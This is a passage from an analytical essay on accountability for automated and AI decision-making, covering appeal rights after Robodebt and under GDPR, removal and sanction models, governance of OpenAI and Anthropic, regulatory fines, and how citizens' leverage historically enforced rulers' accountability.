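| Affordable procedure | Partly met. Appeals were free, but finding old payslips was hard. | Not met without legal aid or a firm willing to take the risk |
| Binding remedy | Met | Not met until the court cases of 2019 and 2021 |

Several recommendations of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) address these gaps. It called for clear ways to seek review wherever government automates decisions, and a proper chance for people to dispute a debt before debt collectors get involved. It also recommended publishing first-tier tribunal rulings that raise significant legal questions, and setting up a system to bring important tribunal rulings to senior officials' attention.

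The Department of Social Services may not have changed its habits. In August 2024 the tribunal cast doubt on another of its methods for recalculating debts. Two months later, the Commonwealth Ombudsman reports, the department announced that it would go on reviewing debts according to its own interpretation of the law. The judge in the class action had already said that if a department thinks a tribunal has made a mistake, it should appeal and let a court decide.

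### Rights to challenge a machine's decision

Robodebt's victims could appeal to a tribunal because the state had made the decision. People refused a loan or a job by a company's AI system often have no equivalent. The main exception is Article 22 of the GDPR, which restricts solely automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects. It allows them if they are necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or made with the person's explicit consent. An organisation relying on a contract or consent must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their side and contest the decision.

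In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice closed a large gap in the right to contest automated decisions. A bank had refused a woman a loan after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA argued that it had only supplied the score and that the bank had made the decision. The court held that producing the score could itself be an automated decision if the bank relied heavily on it. Otherwise SCHUFA could have said that the decision was the bank's, and the bank could have said that it did not understand the score.

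The ruling could matter for AI developers, many of whom sell systems that employers, insurers and landlords use to judge people. A company that sells applicant scores may now have to answer to the applicants if employers simply follow its scores. The case for applying the ruling to the developer of a general-purpose model is weaker, since an employer may have written the instructions that produced the scores.

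Article 22 gives people clear standing to contest a decision but less assurance of an independent review. An employee of the company that made the decision can carry out the review, and nothing guarantees that she will change it. A dissatisfied person can then go to a regulator or a court, which is independent but may be slow. Because the article covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing, a company may also try to evade it by adding a human who approves whatever the system recommends, though the right should still apply if that approval is only a formality.

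In *The Right to Contest AI* (2021), the American legal scholars Margot Kaminski and Jennifer Urban argue that the United States should create an individual right to contest decisions made by AI. They base this right on due process, the American tradition that people should get notice and a hearing before the government deprives them of something important, and adapt that tradition to decisions by companies. They note that a law creating such a right may set an exact procedure or only a broad standard, and may guarantee only a process or also give people substantive grounds for winning a challenge.

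Article 22 requires companies to let people contest decisions but doesn't specify how. American law on credit card bills is much more exact. A bank must investigate a disputed charge within a set time and may not try to collect it in the meantime. Under a similar rule, an Australian could have disputed a robodebt without having to pay it first. Precise procedures suit disputes about facts, such as whether a person earned money in a particular fortnight, but they are harder to write for a complaint that a hiring system selects for the wrong qualities.

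### Appeals that companies design themselves

Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, has gone further than most technology companies in submitting to outside judgment. Its Oversight Board, which began hearing cases in 2020, reviews decisions about what people may post. Meta funds the board through an irrevocable trust, so managers cannot cut off its money because they dislike a ruling. Meta initially committed $130 million and announced a further $150 million in 2022. But the money eventually runs out, and as of 2025 Meta had committed to funding the board only to 2027.

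The Oversight Board's rulings on individual posts bind Meta unless obeying them would break the law. Meta must respond publicly to the board's recommendations about its general rules, but it doesn't have to follow them. By the end of 2021, users had submitted more than a million appeals and the board had published 20 decisions, most of which overturned Meta. The board has become busier since, but a typical user's chance of a hearing is still close to zero. It is more like a court for test cases, whose rulings can help many people if Meta applies them to similar posts and adopts the accompanying recommendations. Meta has adopted many of these recommendations.

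Users can appeal to Meta's Oversight Board, which has real authority over particular posts, but Meta's executives control the rules. In January 2025, Meta loosened its rules on hateful speech and announced the end of its US fact-checking programme without first consulting the board. The board complained that April that the company had acted hastily, but it could not reverse the changes. It was still taking on new kinds of case in 2026, including its first about a permanently disabled account.

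AI developers mostly handle appeals themselves. If a company suspends someone's chatbot account, they can usually ask it to reconsider, which is inexpensive and sometimes works. However, the company is judging its own decision, and people without an account, such as someone a chatbot makes false claims about, may need another route. The EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms to involve people in deciding complaints, and lets users take disputes to certified outside bodies whose decisions are not binding. But legislators wrote those rules for services that publish users' posts, and the rules do not fit private conversations with a chatbot very well.

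### Can anyone contest a model's values?

All these channels work best for decisions about one person, but many of the most important choices in AI are general, such as what a model treats as harmful, how it handles disputed political questions, or whose instructions it follows when they conflict. The people affected by such a choice get no individual notice of it. If a million users each get a slightly slanted answer, each may have lost too little to complain, and none could easily show what answer they would otherwise have received.

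People can sometimes challenge a general rule through a case about one person, as when Amato's case over her debt under Robodebt put income averaging as a whole in doubt. Her lawyers could argue that averaging broke a statute. But usually no statute governs how a chatbot should discuss abortion or when it should refuse to help with a protest, so a user who dislikes the developer's choice has no legal basis for challenging it in court. She can complain to the developer that the model departs from its published principles, but she cannot use that complaint to dispute the principles themselves.

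Public pressure can influence general choices that courts cannot. OpenAI restored GPT-4o after users objected, which is contestation in Pettit's broad sense. But it met hardly any of the five conditions, because the company judged the complaint against itself and could have ignored it.

Developers have also asked the public for advice. In August 2025 OpenAI published the results of an exercise in which about a thousand people from different countries judged how its models should respond to sensitive requests. The company compared their views with its written rules and changed some of them. This gave participants a small say in what the rules were, which ordinary complaints procedures do not offer. But OpenAI chose the questions and decided which disagreements led to changes.

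A stronger arrangement would let recognised groups, such as consumer bodies or associations of teachers and doctors, challenge a published rule before an outside panel. The panel could require the developer to reconsider the rule and give reasons, even if it could not write the rule itself. A group could bring a challenge without finding someone who had been harmed, and no single user would have to bear the cost. People would still have a right to object rather than an equal share in deciding. Somebody would also have to choose the groups, and the leaders of those groups could end up with more influence than everyone else.

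### AI on both sides of a complaint

AI could make it much easier to contest decisions. Many people who received a robodebt had no lawyer and could not see what was wrong with the calculation. A competent AI assistant could have compared a person's payslips with the department's figures, explained the error and drafted an appeal in a few minutes. In *Can LLMs advance democratic values?*, Lazar and Manuali oppose using language models to make formal democratic decisions, but think they could help citizens inform themselves, organise and hold leaders to account. Helping people with appeals is consistent with this view, since a human tribunal would still decide.

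Cheap legal help from AI can also be unreliable. In June 2025 the High Court in London dealt with a claim against Qatar National Bank in which 18 of the 45 cases cited did not exist. The claimant had researched the law with AI tools, and his solicitor had relied on the research without checking it. A person with no solicitor is even less likely to notice invented cases, and may lose a good claim because of them.

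The volume of challenges is a further problem. In Britain, a service called Objector uses AI to find grounds for opposing planning applications and write the objections. Officials who receive hundreds of polished letters have to work out which raise a real issue. Tribunals had little spare capacity even before such tools became common. In the eleven months to May 2024, the Australian tribunal received 42,614 applications of all kinds and took 38 weeks on average to resolve a case, according to the Commonwealth Ombudsman. If appeals doubled and staffing did not, people with urgent claims would wait longer.

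Agencies and companies are likely to automate their replies to appeals. This is harmless when a program finds a missing document or quickly corrects an obvious mistake. But if a program also rejects appeals, the person loses the independent judgment that makes an appeal worthwhile. She may use one AI system to write to a company and get an answer from another, without anyone at the company learning that its rule is wrong.

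Niu (2026) argues in *The Chancellor Trap* that AI in administration can have a similar effect more generally, by letting organisations absorb failures internally before the public can see and contest them. Niu finds that from 2016 to 2024, countries with more capable and more digital governments had fewer publicly recorded AI failures, after allowing for the growth of their AI sectors. This is weak evidence of concealment, because such governments may make fewer mistakes. Niu presents it only as a plausibility test. But the department in the Robodebt case did absorb hundreds of defeats internally, without using AI to do so.

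A language model could sort 13,000 tribunal decisions a year and flag every one that questioned income averaging, so managers could no longer say that nobody has time to read them. It could also group similar complaints, which together could provide evidence about a rule. A tribunal could then hear one of them as a test case and apply the result to the rest. Australia's tax office already has a formal test case programme, and the Commonwealth Ombudsman suggests that other agencies might create one with dedicated funding. If a developer or agency had to pay for such cases and suspend the disputed decisions until the tribunal ruled, it would have a reason to fix a faulty rule before more people complained.

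## Removal and sanction

An official who loses an appeal has to change one decision but normally keeps her job. The threat of removal could also restrain her in the many decisions that nobody appeals. Its effect depends on what she could gain by misusing her position, how much she values keeping it, and how likely she is to be removed for misusing it.

### How the prospect of removal works

Economists have mostly studied this problem in elected politicians. Barro (1973), in *The Control of Politicians*, assumed that politicians pursue their own interests and asked how far the threat of losing the next election would bring those interests into line with the public's. John Ferejohn developed the idea in 1986. Acemoglu (2017), in *Introduction to Political Economy*, teaches a simple version in which voters always remove a politician who takes too much. The model is easy to extend to cases where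 removal is uncertain.

Suppose a minister controls a government AI system. She can misuse it for a single large gain, R, for instance by helping a business she secretly owns. Or she can use it properly and receive a smaller benefit, r, in every period she stays in office, which includes her salary, prestige and any perks the public tolerates. The discount factor, δ, is the value she places today on one unit of benefit in the next period, and q is the chance that misuse leads to her removal.

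1. If she always behaves, her position is worth V = r + δr + δ²r + …, which equals r/(1 − δ).
2. If she misuses the system once and behaves afterwards if she survives, she can expect R + (1 − q)δV.
3. She therefore behaves as long as V ≥ R + (1 − q)δV.
4. Replacing V with r/(1 − δ) and rearranging gives r ≥ R(1 − δ)/(1 − δ + qδ).

If R is 100 and δ is 0.9, the smallest r that makes her behave is 10 when removal is certain. It rises to about 53 when the chance of removal is one in ten. With no chance of removal it is 100, so the public would have to give her as much as she could take by misbehaving.

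Even when removal is certain, the minister keeps some of the gain from misuse, which is why Barro concluded that elections control politicians only partly. Removal is rarely close to certain, because the public has to discover the misuse, a forum that hears of it has to act, and its attempt to remove the minister has to succeed. If each step has an even chance once the previous one has happened, q is one in eight and r has to be about 47. A duty to explain makes only the first step more likely.

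AI could weaken the threat of removal in other ways. A minister who uses a surveillance system against her opponents may gain a great deal and make herself harder to remove, which raises R and lowers q. Someone who expects AI to transform society within a few years may care less about keeping an ordinary job for decades, which would lower δ. If δ falls to 0.5, r has to be 50 even when removal is certain.

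The model also assumes that voters will carry out the threat. Acemoglu points out that if every possible replacement would behave exactly like the incumbent, voters gain nothing by replacing her, so even a slight drawback to doing so gives them a reason to keep her. An official who foresees this has no reason to fear the threat.

Acemoglu's lectures review some evidence that the threat of removal matters in practice. American governors who could not run again raised taxes and spending more than those who could. In Brazil, the federal government audited randomly chosen municipalities, and mayors exposed as corrupt before an election did worse at the polls than similar mayors exposed after it. The effect was stronger in places with more radio stations, which supports the idea that punishment depends on information. But more frequent elections are not always better, since when Argentina assigned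 some legislators shorter terms essentially at random, they put in less effort than colleagues with longer terms.

### Choosing good people instead of punishing bad ones

James Fearon holds that accountability requires sanctions, but he doubts that elections work mainly through fear of punishment. In *Electoral Accountability and the Control of Politicians* (Fearon, 2012), first published in 1999, he argues that elections are better understood as a way to select politicians who are honest and competent and who share the voters' aims. Voters see little of what politicians do and often cannot judge whether it served the public, so they are poor at punishing particular acts, but they may still be able to tell better candidates from worse ones.

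A voter who cares only about the future has reason to punish a minister for what she did last year only if it is evidence of what she will do next year. If the other candidate looks worse, he should keep her. But if her misuse of an AI system reveals that she is dishonest, he has a reason to replace her despite some drawbacks, which makes the threat of removal believable again.

The two mechanisms can therefore work together. *Replacement and Reputation* (Kartik, Lipnowski and Pei, 2025) models politicians who are either good types, who always make an effort, or opportunists, who may shirk. Where conditions favour incentives, the threat of replacement can keep opportunists working indefinitely, though some shirking may persist in the long run. Where conditions are less favourable, nothing fully disciplines the opportunists, and good results depend on replacing them until a good type holds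 the office.

Selection requires better candidates and someone with the power to choose them. It also reduces inferiority less than removal does. The million bondsmen who elect a master for life might choose an unusually kind one, but they would have no power over him afterwards. The people under an AI executive's power would be in much the same position if their only protection were that somebody had chosen him carefully.

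### When sanctions make decisions worse

Stronger sanctions can also lead officials to do the wrong thing. Gersen and Stephenson (2014), in *Over-Accountability*, describe cases in which the people judging an official are rational but badly informed, and so reward bad decisions.

Suppose a government uses an AI system to check benefit claims, and the public thinks it 70 per cent likely that the system works well. Imagine 200 ministers who each decide whether to keep such a system. Half are competent and always judge correctly, so 70 of them keep it and 30 withdraw it. The other half in effect toss a coin, so 50 keep it and 50 withdraw it. Among the ministers who keep the system, 70 out of 120 are competent, or 58 per cent. Among those who withdraw it, 30 out of 80 are competent, or under 38 per cent.

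Voters who want a competent minister but cannot see the evidence before they vote should therefore think less of a minister who withdraws the system, even though every competent minister who withdraws it is right to do so. A minister who knows the system is faulty but wants to keep her job has a reason to leave it running.

Gersen and Stephenson define pandering as choosing a popular policy while believing that an unpopular one would serve people better. They describe four related distortions. Posturing is taking a bold risk to look competent, as an AI executive might by releasing a model before it is ready. Persistence is sticking to a policy despite new evidence against it, because dropping it would look like admitting a mistake. Populism is harming an unpopular group more than the public would want, and what they call political correctness is favouring a sympathetic group more than the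 public would want.

One remedy is to protect some decisions from immediate judgment by giving them to a court or an independent agency, lengthening terms of office, or letting officials deliberate in private. Another is to have a second body oversee the accountable official, though Gersen and Stephenson warn that this can make the distortions worse.

Both remedies have a drawback on Kolodny's view, because they further distance the public from the people with power over it. Secrecy is an especially doubtful remedy for AI, where the public already knows too little. In the example of the 200 ministers, publishing a reliable test of the system before the election would remove the reason to pander, and the minister would still face the voters. The argument is strongest against quick sanctions for decisions that outsiders cannot yet assess, and it does not justify protecting executives from removal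 in general.

### OpenAI's board dismisses its chief executive

In most companies the board of directors can dismiss the chief executive, and shareholders elect the board. OpenAI in 2023 was unusual because the board belonged to a non-profit organisation, and investors did not elect it. On 17 November 2023 the board fired Sam Altman, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Employees revolted and investors pressed for his return. Four days later OpenAI announced that he was coming back, and most of the directors who had removed him left, as Stokel-Walker (2026) recounts in *As Anthropic Goes Public, Who Has the Power to Stop an AI Company?*

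An independent review later concluded that OpenAI's board had removed Sam Altman because of a breakdown in trust, not a concern about AI safety. *OpenAI Ouster About Governance, Not Bad Counsel, Pros Say* (Atkins, 2026) reports that testimony at the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI blamed bad legal advice for what went wrong, while outside experts put more of the blame on poor governance.

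The directors had every legal power they needed, but replacing Altman risked losing the company much of its staff and its investors' support, and they could not make the dismissal last. They also gave employees and the public little explanation, so people who might have supported them had little reason to. Papadopoulos, in *Understanding Accountability in Democratic Governance*, calls formally powerful forums "paper tigers" when they are unwilling to do their job or, like OpenAI's board, willing but unable.

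Employees and investors could reverse the board's decision because the company needed them. ChatGPT already had more than a hundred million users, but they had no part in the dismissal or the return.

### Who could remove an AI controller now?

#### OpenAI

In October 2025, OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose and the interests of the people it affects, as well as shareholders' profits. The non-profit OpenAI Foundation owns about 26 per cent of the company and can appoint and remove all its directors. In *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status*, Bracy (2026) points out that a special share, Class N, would let the Foundation keep control of the board even if it sold its whole stake.

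According to the *OpenAI Report Card*, a website run by critics of the company, nine of the Foundation's eleven directors also sit on the company's board. The exceptions are Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee, and Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who joined in September 2026. A Foundation director who thinks the company's board has failed would therefore usually have to vote against a board they sit on.

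The safety committee can halt the release of a model, even one that meets the company's own safety thresholds. Stokel-Walker reports that, unless the committee steps in, Altman or someone he designates decides whether a model is safe enough to release. The committee's power to halt a release is a valuable control over decisions, but it does not by itself put anyone's job at risk.

#### Anthropic

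Anthropic, the public benefit corporation that makes the Claude models, sold shares to the public for the first time in November 2026. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust elects and removes four of the seven directors. The trust is designed to have five trustees with no financial interest in the company. The seven co-founders control the election of the other three directors through a company that holds a single special share. That share carries 50.1 per cent of the votes on general shareholder matters, enough to elect the founders' candidates even if every other shareholder voted against them. Each continuing founder has one vote on how to use the share, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*.

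The trust cannot directly dismiss Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. It acts through the directors it elects, as NDTV Profit explains in *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* If they refused to act, the trust could replace them and try again. However, the blogger thezvi concludes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the company's share prospectus, that the founders and employees can overrule the trust if they act together.

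The trustees may well be more willing than investors to give up profit for safety. But the founders took part in choosing the first trustees, and Kevin Frazier, a law professor whom Stokel-Walker interviewed, describes the arrangement as partly a gamble on the trustees' character. That makes it a form of selection in Fearon's sense. Because the trust elects most of the board, stock exchange rules treat Anthropic as a "controlled company" and exempt it from the requirement to have an independent nominating committee. According to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, Anthropic has used the exemption to put its president, Daniela Amodei, who is the chief executive's sister, on its nominating committee.

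#### Meta and xAI

Mark Zuckerberg is Meta's chief executive and chairman, and his special shares give him a majority of the votes. xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, is now part of the rocket company SpaceX, where Elon Musk is chief executive and has majority control. Both men can therefore vote out any director who tries to dismiss them. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, compares Anthropic's special shares to theirs. The comparison holds for outside investors, who cannot outvote the insiders at any of these companies. It holds less well for the chief executive, since Amodei has one founder's vote out of seven and does not control the trust.

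| Company | Who chooses the directors | What limits the chief executive's hold on the job |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | The OpenAI Foundation | The board can dismiss him, but most of the Foundation's directors also sit on it |
| Anthropic | The trust chooses four, the founders' vote decides the other three | The trust can replace a majority of the board |
| Meta | Shareholders, with a majority of votes held by Zuckerberg | Very little inside the company |
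| xAI, as part of SpaceX | Shareholders, with a majority of votes held by Musk | Very little inside the company |

#### State attorneys general

The attorneys general of California and Delaware have influenced OpenAI from outside. They supervise charities, so they had a say in what happened to the assets of OpenAI's non-profit. In May 2025 OpenAI dropped a plan under which the non-profit would have given up control of the business. Engadget's *OpenAI’s new for-profit plan leaves many unanswered questions* reports that OpenAI's chairman said it did so after hearing from civic leaders and talking to the two attorneys general. The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025) lists the concessions he won that October, including promises about safety and the use of charitable assets.

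By June 2026 a coalition of 42 attorneys general was investigating OpenAI over user safety, its use of data and the protection of children (Stan, 2026, *42 state AGs probe OpenAI days after IPO filing*). An attorney general can sue, demand documents and attach conditions to a settlement, but cannot simply dismiss a chief executive. Voters in California and Delaware elect their attorneys general, which gives them a small, indirect share in controlling OpenAI that a user in Nairobi does not have.

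#### What is left for the people affected

Fearon gives the accountability of chief executives to their boards, and of boards to stockholders, as ordinary examples. Users and the people AI systems judge are not part of that chain. They cannot vote for directors, trustees or the Foundation's board.

Directors of a public benefit corporation must consider the people the company affects, but they decide how to weigh those people's interests, as Mint's *OpenAI has deleted the word ‘safely’ from its mission* notes. Delaware law lets only shareholders sue to enforce the duty, and in a listed company they must own at least 2 per cent of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. An applicant whom a model wrongly rejects may therefore have no way to make the directors consider the applicant's interests, even when the law requires them to.

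Buying a few Anthropic shares would not help her much, because they would give her only a few votes in elections that the founders cannot lose. Even at a company where every share carries the same vote, the influence that people buy goes mostly to the rich, so buying shares could not meet Kolodny's requirement that everyone subject to a power have the same opportunity to influence it.

### Fines and investigations

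Legal sanctions do not depend on a company's voting rules. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine providers of general-purpose AI models for breaking the EU's AI Act. The maximum fine is 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher.

For Anthropic, the maximum such fine would be about $138 million if imposed in 2026 and at least $990 million if imposed in 2027, because the law uses turnover in the preceding financial year. The company took in $4.6 billion in 2025 and more than $33 billion in the first nine months of 2026, according to newmoney's *Οι 240.000 λέξεις της Anthropic που τρομάζουν τους επενδυτές*.

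A company deciding whether to break a rule would also consider its chance of escaping punishment. Suppose, for illustration, that it expects a one in ten chance of the maximum fine and otherwise no fine. Its expected loss in 2027 would be about $99 million, roughly a day's revenue. Real fines are often well below the maximum, which would make the expected loss smaller. A breach that brought an important model to market a few weeks early could be worth more than $99 million.

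The Commission's stronger power is to order a company to restrict or withdraw a model. Losing access to the European market would cost a large developer far more than a fine. But withdrawal also hurts the people and businesses who rely on the model, so the Commission may hesitate to order it, much as OpenAI's board found that it could not do without Altman.

Another weakness of fines is that the company pays them. The loss is spread across thousands of shareholders and can leave the people who decide what an AI system does unaffected. Regulators can sometimes act against individuals. In 2023 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, finalised an order over poor data security at the alcohol delivery company Drizly. The order imposed duties on the chief executive that would still apply if he moved to other companies.

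On 30 September 2026 an official confirmed to Reuters that an FTC inquiry into the AI industry covered Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers. An inquiry can force companies to hand over records that users cannot obtain, although it does not mean that any of them has broken the law. The FTC usually cannot fine a company for a first unfair or deceptive practice. Instead, it has to secure an order and then seek penalties if the company breaks it.

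The day before that confirmation, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies agreed to have internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee responsible for them. The accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it, though Trump called it "morally binding". On 4 October he named Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead a new "Super Intelligence Force". This makes a government official responsible for the subject without making the accord enforceable.

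The accord could still have some effect. An auditor's critical report might give a board or an investor a reason to act. A company that advertises its compliance with the accord while ignoring it could face a claim that it deceived its customers or shareholders, and the FTC and the courts can punish such deception. Those sanctions would be for the false statement, so a company that openly withdrew from the accord would probably risk only its reputation.

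### Leaving as a sanction

Customers can stop paying without anyone's permission. If enough of them cancel, the company can quickly change a decision, as OpenAI's return of GPT-4o suggests, and its executives may lose money or even their jobs.

Anthropic's recent results show that customers respond to what a developer offers. Thezvi attributes the company's slower growth in the third quarter of 2026 partly to users' dislike of several of its models, and also mentions a problem with another model's data retention terms. But revenue grew by 45 per cent in three months, and departing customers put little pressure on a company that is gaining new ones so quickly.

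Customers also have very unequal power to punish a company by leaving. According to newmoney, five customers supplied a quarter of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026. That is an average of about $1.65 billion each. Someone paying $20 a month would have paid $180 over the same period, so losing one of those five customers could cost Anthropic as much revenue as losing about nine million individual subscribers. Large customers may use that power to demand lower prices or better service, but they have little reason to use it on behalf of the people they judge with the model.

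Exit does not help people who are not customers, such as job applicants whom an employer screens with AI. It also fails when rivals behave alike. A user who objects to a developer keeping his conversations gains nothing by moving to a competitor that keeps them too. Where a system has become necessary for work or study, a threat to leave is not believable, because leaving would hurt the user far more than the company.

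Even when people hurt a company by leaving, they gain no right to an answer from its managers, who may not learn what was wrong. If 50,000 people cancel, the reason could be the price, the politics of the AI's answers or the use of their data.

### Voting officials out

Citizens cannot cancel a state's AI system, but in a democracy they can vote to remove the people in charge of it. Ana, whose disability payments an AI system wrongly stopped, has a vote that counts as much as anyone else's, and it gives her a stronger sanction than any user has against a company. Ben, the foreign resident, cannot vote and can only hope that Ana considers his interests when she does.

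A voter gets one choice every few years and has to use it to judge the economy, hospitals, schools and everything else a government does. A minister could run the benefit system badly and stay in office because voters like her party's tax policy. *Political Accountability Under Moral Hazard* (Ramos, 2023) describes how voters often cannot tell whether bad results come from mismanagement or from events outside a politician's control. An AI system gives officials one more outside cause to blame. If the system fails, voters may not know whether the minister ignored warnings about it or its supplier hid the fault from her.

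Voters also cannot remove some officials directly. They did not elect Marco Rubio as Secretary of State, so they can judge his "Catch and Revoke" policy only through the president who appointed him, and that president cannot be elected again. In the model this is close to a q of zero. However, Congress can still impeach the president, and voters can still punish his party, as they had the opportunity to do in the November 2026 midterm elections.

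AI companies and their investors put large sums into those elections. Leading the Future, a political fund whose backers include the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said it had raised $125 million in 2025. It favours light national rules for AI and opposes a patchwork of state laws. Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports stronger safeguards. Meta funded its own political committees.

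Spending of this kind does not cancel anyone's vote, and some of the companies' money supported candidates who wanted stricter rules. But people who control AI or profit from it were paying on both sides, and they had far more opportunity to influence the result than Ana did. Kolodny's defence of companies is most vulnerable here, because it relies on citizens having an equal say over the state that regulates those companies.

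The money can also turn the threat of removal against legislators who try to regulate AI. In November 2025 Leading the Future chose as its first target Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had sponsored the RAISE Act and was running for Congress. Legislators in other states could see, before anyone had voted, that proposing a similar law might bring a well-funded campaign against them, so the group's advertisements could discourage such laws even if Bores won.

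## How dependence on citizens has enforced accountability

Elections, boards and courts can remove people from power only if those people leave when told to. A president who loses an election may still command the police and the army. The model of a minister weighing misuse against the risk of removal depends on her leaving once the voters reject her. Why, then, have the powerful so often obeyed rules that allow others to remove them?

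One explanation for why rulers have accepted accountability is that they needed the people they ruled. Subjects have leverage when they can hurt the powerful by withholding work, taxes, military service or obedience, or by revolting. A ruler who would lose his revenue or his army by ignoring an election may be better off accepting the result. *Constitutions and Commitment* (North and Weingast 1989) calls a constitution self-enforcing if the main parties still have an incentive to keep to it after agreeing to it.

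### Four things that subjects can withhold

#### Taxes

A ruler can take money by force, but people hide it, move it or produce less. Bates and Lien (1985), in *A note on taxation, development, and representative government*, argue that a government may therefore do better to bargain, giving taxpayers some of the policies they want so that they pay more willingly. The bargain tends to be better for people whose assets can move, such as merchants who can ship their goods to another port, than for farmers, whose wealth is in land. This implies that rulers will answer to people who can take their wealth elsewhere, who may be a small part of the population.

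England is the standard case. The Stuart kings, who came to the throne in 1603, regularly spent more than they received. Parliament offered them taxes in exchange for limits on their power, but the kings often dissolved it and looked for money elsewhere. In 1617 James I borrowed about £100,000 in London for one year at 10 per cent interest, and the lenders did not get their principal back until 1628. In the 1630s new customs duties brought Charles I close to solvency, and he governed without Parliament for as long as the money lasted.

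In 1688 Parliament's supporters drove out James II, and Parliament gave the crown to William and Mary on new terms. Only Parliament could raise new taxes, and it soon won the right to audit how the government spent them. North and Weingast give two reasons why the Crown kept to these terms. The Crown's opponents had already dethroned two kings, so William had reason to take the threat of removal seriously. Parliament also voted him enough money to fight a major war against France, so he had less to gain from breaking the rules. Government borrowing rose more than tenfold in nine years, which North and Weingast take as a sign that lenders now trusted the government to repay.

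Members of Parliament protected this power over the Crown even when it cost them money. According to *Money and the Making of the British Constitution* (Tomkins, 2026), they insisted on raising the land tax, which many of them paid, instead of customs and excise duties. The Crown did not control the collection of the land tax.

Historians disagree about how much 1688 changed. *Was the Glorious Revolution a Constitutional Watershed?* (2012) reports critics' arguments that the most important reforms came gradually before the revolution, and that interest rates on government debt did not fall sharply after it. Koyama (2026), in *Political and Institutional Development in England*, uses records of 750 members of Parliament to study how coalitions formed and broke up, and emphasizes religion and foreign policy as well as the power of the Crown. Stasavage (2002), in *Credible commitment in early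 modern Europe*, argues that giving several bodies a veto makes a government's promises more credible only where the balance of partisan interests is right.

A need for revenue does not always make rulers accountable, either. When the Hundred Years' War began in the fourteenth century, the kings of England and France made similar demands on their subjects. Harriss, in *War and the emergence of the English parliament, 1297-1360*, finds that taxation made parliament central in England, while in France it strengthened local autonomy and later absolute monarchy. Deborah Boucoyannis, writing for the Scholars Strategy Network, argues that the English Crown was strong enough to make powerful people pay, which gave them a reason to attend parliament, where taxes were set. She rejects the common assumption that parliaments emerge where society is strong and rulers are weak. Moore points out that governments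 in poor countries today may tax by coercion and worsen relations with their citizens.

According to *No taxation without administration*, the people who fought tax collectors were mostly peasants and the urban poor. But the Crown made the parliamentary bargain of 1688 with the wealthy, who had a standing assembly to bargain through. The Crown became more accountable to them, but most of its subjects still had no vote.

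#### Labour

A strike reduces an employer's output from the first day, and workers don't need property to take part. It works if they can hold out longer than the employer and are hard to replace. When a strike spreads across a whole economy, it puts pressure on the government too.

In early 1893 only about 137,000 Belgians could vote in national elections. That April parliament rejected a proposal for universal male suffrage, and the Belgian Workers' Party called a general strike. Within a week, after deadly clashes, parliament gave every man over 25 a vote, and extra votes to men with property or education. The electorate grew about tenfold. But another general strike in 1902, against the extra votes, failed, and Belgian men got equal votes only after the First World War.

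Workers at AI companies still have leverage, as OpenAI's staff showed in 2023 when they helped bring back Sam Altman, but the staff used it for their own purposes.

#### Military service

A government with a small professional army needs to satisfy only that army, but one that needs millions of men has to persuade many of them to fight willingly, and it also trains and arms them. Before the First World War, about 60 per cent of British men could vote. The residence rules would have excluded many soldiers who had been away at the front, which was hard to defend during the war. An Act of 1918 gave the vote to almost all men aged 21 or over, to men aged 19 or over who had served in the war, and to most women over 30. The electorate rose from about 8 million to 21 million.

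Governments have also taken military service without giving much in return. Prussia conscripted men throughout the nineteenth century, but until 1918 it weighted their votes by how much tax they paid. Black Americans fought in both world wars and came home to Southern states that kept most of them from voting. In both cases the state could compel people to serve, and they could not get the rest of the army or the electorate to take their side.

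#### Obedience

Rulers depend on other people to do almost everything they order. In March 1920 right-wing rebels led by Wolfgang Kapp took over Berlin and declared a new government. Senior civil servants refused to follow their orders and the central bank refused to give them money, while a general strike shut down much of the country. The rebels gave up after four days. The officials' refusal needed far fewer people than the strike because the officials held positions the rebels could not do without.

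Refusal can also help those who want to overthrow an elected government, as it did when the German army's leaders declined to fight the rebels. And a single refusal may achieve nothing. In 1989 Major General Xu Qinxian refused to lead his troops against the protesters in Beijing. His superiors replaced him, and other officers led the soldiers who cleared the streets. A court later sent Xu to prison.

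Citizens' other kinds of leverage depend heavily on the possibility that police and soldiers will refuse orders. If police and soldiers always obey, a ruler can seize taxes, break strikes and force men into the army, though he will probably get less from unwilling subjects than from willing ones.

### When revolt pays

Economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson have a theory of democratisation based on the threat of revolution. Acemoglu (2026) teaches a version in *Institutional Change, Democratization and Persistence* in which a small elite and a poor majority share a country's income. The elite need not be the rich, and Acemoglu and Robinson (2006) give the examples of white people in South Africa and, at times, the military in Argentina.

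Let θ be the elite's share of national income, and let μ be the share of the economy that a revolution would permanently destroy. In the model, any revolution succeeds, and the poor then divide what is left.

1. Without a revolution or any redistribution, the poor receive 1 − θ of the original income.
2. After a revolution, they receive 1 − μ of it.
3. They gain by revolting only if 1 − μ is greater than 1 − θ, which means that θ must be greater than μ.

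Suppose the elite take 60 per cent of what the economy produces and the poor get the other 40. If a revolution would destroy half the economy, the poor would gain by it, because they would get the remaining 50 per cent. If it would destroy 70 per cent, they would be left with only 30, and the elite could safely ignore them.

This condition simplifies real revolutions, which often fail and expose the people who take part to risks that others avoid. Acemoglu deals with this unequal risk only by assuming that all the poor share the gains equally. The model represents the difficulty of acting together through changes in μ. In most years μ is 1, because the poor are too disorganised to gain anything from a revolution. Occasionally, perhaps because of a war or an economic crisis, they can organise and μ falls.

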